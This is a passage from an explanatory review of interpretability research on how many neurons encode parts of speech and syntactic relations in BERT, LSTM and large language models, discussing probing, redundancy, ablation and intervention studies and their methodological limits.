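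This redundancy depends on how wide the layer is. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, a probe needed about 90% of them. They suspect that redundancy is unavoidable in a wide layer. Durrani and colleagues had suggested that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, adds to the redundancy in language models. But in ResNet50, redundancy hardly changed when the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.8. BERT might behave differently, and nobody has repeated this experiment with BERT or a similar language model.

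Nanda and colleagues also found that dropping neurons hurts some classes much more than others. If the same is true of grammatical labels, a two-point loss on parts of speech could come mostly from a few labels. Random neurons would then be a worse substitute on those labels than the average suggests.

Current text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search, are also highly redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions only slightly reduces retrieval and classification performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) compared keeping the first dimensions of each vector with keeping a random selection and found no meaningful difference. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that in BERT fine-tuned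 for a single task, two or three well-chosen neurons can nearly match the full vector on most tasks.

### A signal that no single neuron carries

When several neurons carry copies of the same information, a spread-out property looks concentrated. A property that lies along a single direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, can look spread out if that direction doesn't line up with any one neuron.

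In a hypothetical layer of 100 neurons, a verb raises every neuron's activation by 1, and any other word lowers it by 1. Unrelated information also moves each activation up or down by about 10, but these movements always cancel out across the layer. The sum of all 100 activations is therefore +100 for verbs and −100 for other words, so this one number is enough to identify every verb. A single neuron is nearly useless for identifying verbs, because the unrelated movements are about ten times as large as the signal.

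If the unrelated movements follow a bell curve and half the words are verbs, the best linear probe on any $n$ of the neurons has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{100-n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Neurons kept | 1 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 87 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 54.0 | 63.1 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 100 |

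With a margin of 0.5 points, the minimal set contains 87 neurons, although the property occupies only one dimension. Rotating the axes so that one pointed along the sum would reduce the count to one without changing the information.

Parts of speech in BERT don't look much like this example, since a random 5% of the neurons already gives most of the accuracy. But syntax does occupy far fewer directions than a layer has neurons. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between word vectors match distances in a dependency tree. In *Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad*, for example, *Musharraf* is one step from *meets*, two from *city* and three from *the*. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance

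$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)^{\!\top}\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

between the vectors of words $i$ and $j$ as close as possible to the number of steps between them. Linking the words with the smallest predicted distances then gives a tree.

From layer 7 of BERT-base, this method recovered 79.8% of the links between words, compared with 59.8% for the best baseline, a recurrent network with random weights. The number of rows in $B$ limits how many directions the probe can use. Hewitt and Manning found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 rows, although each vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large. Each row can combine values from all the neurons in the layer, so the result doesn't imply that 64 or 128 neurons would be enough.

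### Counting directions instead of neurons

Hernandez and Andreas (2021) compared the two counts in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. Working on one layer at a time, they compressed its vectors into a few learned directions, trained a small neural network on the result, and looked for the smallest number of directions that kept accuracy within 5 points of the best. The table shows this number for five layers of BERT.

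| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Dependency labelling | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Finding the word that a word depends on | 13 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 20 |

Ten directions can be enough for 45 parts of speech because each label takes up a region of the space rather than needing its own direction. The classifier's flexibility alone does not explain this result. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced each word's part of speech with a random label, the probe needed between 26 and 256 directions to come within 5 points of its best accuracy.

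Hernandez and Andreas write that relations between words are encoded less compactly than categories such as part of speech, but their figures support this in every layer only for finding the word that another depends on. Dependency labelling takes one or two more directions than part-of-speech tagging in layers 0 and 1 but fewer in layers 4, 8 and 12, even though it takes about three times the share of neurons in LCA. Syntax may therefore need more neurons partly because of how its directions lie relative to the neurons, and not just because of how much information it involves. However, a margin of 5 points is generous, and the last few points could take many more directions.

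Hernandez and Andreas counted neurons by starting from a probe with ten directions and setting its input neurons to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. They could keep as few as 512 of a layer's 768 neurons without a significant drop in accuracy on parts of speech, but accuracy on dependency labelling began to fall right away. They conclude that the directions are mostly not aligned with individual neurons.

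Like the first ablation test, this experiment doesn't retrain the probe. The ten directions could use every neuron in the layer, and the probe can't adjust when some neurons are removed. Hernandez and Andreas call their neuron count an upper bound, and it is probably a very loose one. When Stańczak and colleagues retrained probes on multilingual BERT, a random third of the last layer's neurons was enough to recover most of what the probes could learn about grammatical features.

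### What does a minimal neuron set show?

If a property's minimal neuron set has 400 neurons, a linear probe using only those neurons comes close to the accuracy of one using all of them. This doesn't show that the other neurons lack the information, or how many dimensions the property occupies. Other neurons may hold copies of the signal even when the set is small, and a property that lies along a single direction can still require a large set. The 2020 statement by Durrani and colleagues that simpler tasks are "localized in fewer neurons" is therefore safe only as a claim about how many neurons a probe needs. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues concluded that many sets of neurons carry the same information.

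The comparison between tasks is more reliable, because chunking needs more neurons than part-of-speech tagging even when the ranking isn't used. With about 400 neurons selected by Dalvi and colleagues' clustering, the probe is almost as accurate on parts of speech as the full probe, but it needs about 800 to come within half a point on chunking. The difference between the tasks is better understood as how many of BERT's neurons a probe needs to sample than as the size of a region that stores each property.

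## Does the model itself use the top-ranked neurons?

Multilingual BERT uses many of its top-ranked neurons, at least for grammatical features such as gender and tense. Shifting the values of 50 top-ranked neurons in one layer gave the wrong gender but the right dictionary form in 37% of its Spanish predictions. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero had almost no effect, probably because other neurons carry the same information. In newer models, switching off a selected group of about 1% of the neurons harms grammar more than switching off a random 1%. But none of these experiments compares chunking or CCG supertagging with word-level properties, so they can't confirm that a model uses more neurons for syntax.

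### Encoded and used information

A probe learns its own weights, separate from those the model's later layers apply to the same neurons, so it can rely heavily on a neuron that the model barely uses. For example, a neuron might separate verbs from nouns perfectly but have almost no effect on the output because the later layers' weights for it are close to zero.

Much of what a probe can read from a model's vectors may be a by-product of other information in them. A vector that identifies a word also lets a probe predict anything that is always true of that word. For example, Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random label. A probe can recover many of these labels from ELMo's vectors, but ELMo can't have used them, because the researchers invented them after it was trained.

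Antverg and Belinkov distinguish between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. To study this difference, they changed neurons inside the running model, because ablating neurons in a probe's input doesn't affect the model itself.

### Zeroing neurons in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tested number and tense in English, and number, tense and gender in Spanish and French. They worked on one layer at a time (2, 7 or 12), each with 768 neurons. The model received sentences with no words hidden, so it normally output the word already at each position. For every word with the feature being tested, they changed the top-ranked neurons, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model output.

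In most cases, setting about 400 neurons to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the model's errors. When errors did increase, few were grammatical. The model mostly produced common words such as *and* or *if*, and with 600 to 700 neurons at zero it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. The order in which neurons were zeroed made no clear difference, and in some cases zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first changed the grammatical feature more often than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

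The most likely reason is that many neurons encode a word's gender, so zeroing some leaves the others to determine the output. The task was also easy, since the model only had to reproduce a word it had been given. The same neurons might matter more if the model had to predict a missing word from its context.

### Shifting neurons towards another label

Antverg and Belinkov then tried to change the information instead of removing it. To turn a word with label $z$, such as masculine, into one with label $z'$, such as feminine, they changed the value $h_i$ of each chosen neuron to

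$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

Here $q_i(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on words with label $z$. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets the step size, from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron down to 0 for the lowest-ranked. The maximum of 8 was a compromise chosen after testing values from 1 to 12, because larger steps changed the feature more often but also caused more unrelated errors.

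These steps are large. Suppose the highest-ranked neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, and its value for the current masculine word is 0.3. The formula adds 8 times the difference between the averages, giving 0.3 + 8 × 0.3 = 2.7, far above the feminine average.

Antverg and Belinkov counted how often the output had the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value of the feature. A changed word alone wouldn't show that the neurons carry that feature, since the model could have lost the word altogether. When they shifted tense, changing *makes* to *made* counted as a success, but changing it to *make* or *prepared* did not.

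For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons gave the correct lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, and 49% of all predictions were wrong. Zeroing the same neurons gave 0% and 1%, respectively.

An example shows how the two interventions can have such different effects. Suppose 100 neurons all take the value +1 on feminine words and −1 on masculine ones, and the later layers add them up, so a feminine word has a sum of +100. Zeroing ten of the neurons lowers the sum to +90, which still clearly means feminine. Shifting the same ten by eight times the difference between the feminine and masculine averages moves each from +1 to −15. The sum drops to −60, and the word now counts as masculine.

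A successful shift therefore shows that the rest of the model responds to these neurons, but the model might work just as well without them.

### Which ranking changes the output most?

Antverg and Belinkov shifted more and more neurons until the share of predicted words with the correct lemma but the wrong value stopped rising much. The table gives that share for layer 2 of multilingual BERT, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. The LCA column is for their modified version of the method, which ranks neurons by average absolute weight.

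| Feature | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
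| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |

Probeless has the highest share for every feature except English tense, where LCA is one point ahead but needs twice as many neurons. In the probing experiments, Probeless usually did worse than the other two methods.

One reason is that a small probe does best with neurons that complement one another, while an intervention has to outweigh all the neurons that still carry the original value. When many neurons carry the same information, the intervention works better if it shifts as many of them as it can, and Probeless tends to rank such neurons high together.

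The formula also favours Probeless. It moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages for the two labels. For a feature with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so the same scaling factors move its top neurons the furthest. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, but the larger steps may account for part of its lead. A fairer comparison would move each method's neurons by the same total distance.

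The Gaussian ranking did worst on most features, although the Gaussian probe had often been the most accurate. Antverg and Belinkov take this as further evidence that the probe's results depended more on the classifier, especially its memorising, than on the selected neurons. Probeless caused more errors of other kinds than the other two rankings, so the neurons it ranks highly probably carry information about more than the feature in question.

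Probeless had a less clear advantage in XLM-R, where LCA did about as well. The advantage returned in models trained on a single language, which were also easier to control. In a Spanish BERT, for example, shifting 30 neurons in layer 2 changed grammatical number correctly in 61% of predictions, compared with 35% for 60 neurons in multilingual BERT.

These results give some evidence on whether properties concentrate in few neurons or spread across many. With Probeless, 30 to 90 neurons, or 4 to 12% of a layer, were enough to get nearly the full effect. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found an average of 35 neurons with their probe, which is the same order of magnitude. But the count depends on the size of the steps, and even the full effect was small for grammatical number in English. The experiments also cover only features of individual words, so they don't show whether changing a syntactic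 relation would take more neurons.

### Two number units in a recurrent network

Researchers studied subject–verb agreement, a relation between words, with interventions before they applied such methods to BERT. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined an LSTM, a recurrent network in which every unit has a memory cell. Their network had two layers of 650 units. These units are positions in a layer's output, so they correspond to positions in the output of a BERT layer, not to its MLP neurons.

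Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on this test. Removing unit 776 or unit 988 had an unusually large effect. Without unit 776, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences like *the boys near the car greet the guy*, where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. Without unit 988, it fell from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural.

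The two units work as a memory for the number of the subject. An LSTM updates the content $C_t$ of each memory cell at every word by

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, both between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old and new content to keep. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, number 1150, that is active from the subject to the verb. Its connections push $f_t$ towards 1 and $i_t$ towards 0 in both number units. The cells therefore keep the number of *boys* while the network processes *car*.

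For simple sentences such as *the boy greets the guy*, no single unit mattered. Many other units also encode number, but they track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when no other noun comes between subject and verb. Zeroing ten of these short-range units together lowered performance on the simple sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten.

This result goes against Durrani and colleagues' explanation for the high neuron counts for syntax, which is that relations between distant words need more neurons. In this network, the harder, more syntactic case depends on two number units and the units that control them, while the easy case is spread over many units. The key findings also held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the network from different random starting weights.

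### Agreement in multilingual transformers

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) found almost the opposite in a transformer. The study covered multilingual BERT, several single-language versions of BERT, GPT-2, and XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. Its units are also neurons, 9,984 in each BERT model and 25,600 in XGLM.

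They avoided both zeros and artificially large steps by copying values from another sentence. For *The doctor near the cars* followed by a missing verb, they gave a neuron the value it would have had if the subject were *doctors*. They then measured the ratio

$$y = \frac{p(\text{plural verb})}{p(\text{singular verb})}$$

before and after the change. The neuron's effect is the average of $y_{\text{after}}/y_{\text{before}} - 1$. If the model gives *observe* a probability of 0.1 and *observes* 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. If copying the neuron's value raises the ratio to 0.5, the effect is 1.

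Mueller and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects, then changed them in growing groups to see how many take part, adding about 1% at a time in the BERT models and 0.5% in XGLM. When the subject stood directly before the verb, the effect usually peaked with about 5 to 20% of the neurons changed. The peak came at 5.8% in English BERT and ranged from 2.9% for Dutch to 29.8% for French in multilingual BERT.

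In sentences such as *The farmers that the parent loves confuse...*, where a relative clause comes between subject and verb, almost every added group of XGLM neurons increased the effect. Mueller and colleagues conclude that long-range agreement is spread across most of XGLM's neurons, while short-range agreement is more concentrated.

The contrast with the LSTM may come from the architecture. A recurrent network has to carry the subject's number through every word between the subject and the verb, so a dedicated memory is useful. In a transformer, attention can retrieve information about the subject directly in many layers. The methods also differ. Lakretz and colleagues found the number units by zeroing one unit at a time, which reveals only units that no other unit can replace. Mueller and colleagues counted every neuron that adds to the effect, including any redundant ones.

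For the same reason, their percentages are not comparable to the sizes of minimal neuron sets. The effect peaks when adding more neurons would start to reduce it, which can happen long after a much smaller group has changed the model's choice of verb.

The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. In multilingual BERT, the peak effect for simple agreement was about 340, while changing all the neurons, which is the same as changing the subject, had an effect close to zero. Mueller and colleagues suggest that many neurons are highly sensitive to agreement, but that others with weak preferences in the opposite direction mask their effect. However, changing only some neurons produces a vector that mixes values from two sentences. Each value occurs naturally, but the combination may never occur, so the large effect could be partly a response to an unusual input.

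The neurons with the largest effects on agreement seem to be specific to it. In English, the top 30 overlapped between sentence types but hardly at all with the top 30 for common word pairs such as *police officer*. In multilingual BERT, the top agreement neurons rarely overlapped between languages.

### Do different kinds of agreement share neurons?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of work to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, the benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on which Wang and colleagues tested their grammaticality probes. For each phenomenon, they compared the size of every neuron's activation at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then selected the 1% of neurons with the clearest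 difference. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, this is about 860 neurons.

They selected the neurons on half of the sentence pairs, set them to zero and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

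The models use some of the selected neurons, but they can do most of the task without them. Models of this kind score around 80% on BLiMP and guessing gives 50%, so a loss of 7.61 points is roughly a quarter of their advantage over guessing. When 5% of neurons are zeroed, the choice of neurons makes little difference, probably because zeroing thousands of random neurons damages the model in so many ways that any specific effect is hard to see.

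The losses also varied widely between models. When the selected 1% of neurons were set to zero, Gemma 3 lost 20.91 points and Mistral lost 12.72, but DeepSeek's model lost only 0.76, less than the average loss from zeroing random neurons. Setting neurons to a model's mean activation instead of zero narrowed the average gap, with losses of 7.88 points for selected neurons and 5.82 for random ones. The mean is practically zero in five of the models, so the higher loss for random neurons compared with zeroing probably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

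The study's main finding is that agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as *themselves* and its antecedent all shared neurons. Two phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of their selected neurons, compared with 6 to 8% for an agreement phenomenon and an unrelated one. About 1% would overlap by chance.

Some of that overlap may not be syntactic. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, leaving the sentence grammatical, the neurons that responded to the change had a 13% overlap with the agreement neurons. They interpret the agreement neurons as primarily syntactic, but 13% is close to the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement. They also didn't test whether zeroing the neurons for one kind of agreement harms the model's performance on another,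 which would show whether the model uses the shared neurons for both.

The researchers fixed the number of neurons in each set in advance, so the study provides little evidence about whether a phenomenon depends on few neurons or many. It does suggest that models have no general set of syntax neurons, since no neuron in any model was among the selected 1% for all 67 phenomena.

### Switching off word-class neurons in Llama 3

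Only one of these interventions deals with parts of speech. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for MLP neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that affect whether the next word the model produces is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

They used unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and kept only those where the class of the next word was predictable. Another language model continued each sentence in ten ways, each beginning with a word of the same class as the original next word. They then scored each MLP neuron with integrated gradients, which raises the neuron's value from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction.

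In each layer, they took the 100 MLP neurons that were most often among the highest-scoring for each word class, and kept only those that appeared unevenly across the four classes. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of all MLP neurons. The table shows how often the next word changed class when they switched these neurons off, compared with switching off the same number of random MLP neurons in each layer.

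| Original class of the next word | Selected MLP neurons | Random MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The model evidently uses these MLP neurons more than random ones, but it is less clear that they specialise in grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected them for their strong influence on predictions, so switching them off should disrupt the output more than switching off random ones, whatever their function. Any change of class counted, so general damage that made the model produce *and* instead of a verb would also raise the percentage. A stricter control would switch off MLP neurons that are just as influential but appear equally often for all four classes.

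They also apparently switched off the same 5,228 neurons for every class, since that total includes the neurons selected for all four classes. The results therefore can't show that nouns and verbs depend on different MLP neurons, or that one class depends on more of them than another.

The figure of 1.1% follows from the limit of 100 neurons per class and layer, so it doesn't measure how few neurons are enough either. With a limit of 200, the same procedure selects about 10,600 neurons. To get a count comparable to those in the probing studies, one would have to switch off increasing numbers of MLP neurons for one class at a time and see where the effect levels off.

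### MLP neurons with negative inputs

In Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, the selection uses no linguistic labels at all. The pre-activation of an MLP neuron is the value that goes into its nonlinear function. In Llama 3.1 this function is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU gives different outputs for different negative inputs. For example, −1 becomes −0.27 and −6 becomes −0.015. An MLP neuron can therefore separate two words even if its pre-activation is negative for both, although researchers have often treated such neurons as inactive. In Pythia, which uses a similar activation function, Kong and colleagues found a neuron that gives *for* and *the* clearly different negative values.

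In each layer, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve, and changed any negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero. As a control, they did the same to the MLP neurons whose pre-activations are closest to a bell curve, adding more neurons until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as it did with the 1% changed. This took 40% of the MLP neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

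The table shows percent accuracy on BLiMP and on a second set of paired sentences called Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), as well as average accuracy across eight tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | Other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
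| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | Other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | Other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

The control makes this better evidence of specialisation than the Llama 3 experiment on word classes. In Llama and Mistral, changing the selected MLP neurons hurt grammar more than changing the much larger control group did, while changing the control group hurt other tasks more. Changing a random 1% lowered accuracy on the grammar tests by at most 0.3 points. In Qwen, changing the selected neurons also lowered scores on the other tests slightly more than changing the control group did, so it doesn't show the same division.

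"Syntax" is also too broad a term for what the models lost. Llama's accuracy fell almost to chance on TSE but dropped less than four points on BLiMP, which covers many more phenomena. TSE tests only subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as *themselves*, and words such as *ever* that normally need a negative context. The last group was especially sensitive. Changing the selected MLP neurons in only the first four layers of Llama raised the error rate on these words by about 20 points.

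For these constructions, about 140 MLP neurons per layer do something that the rest of the network can't replace. This is stronger evidence of concentration than a small minimal neuron set, which may have many equally good alternatives. But Kong and colleagues chose the MLP neurons by the shape of their distribution, so their experiment can't show how many neurons any one property needs, or whether syntax needs more neurons than parts of speech do.
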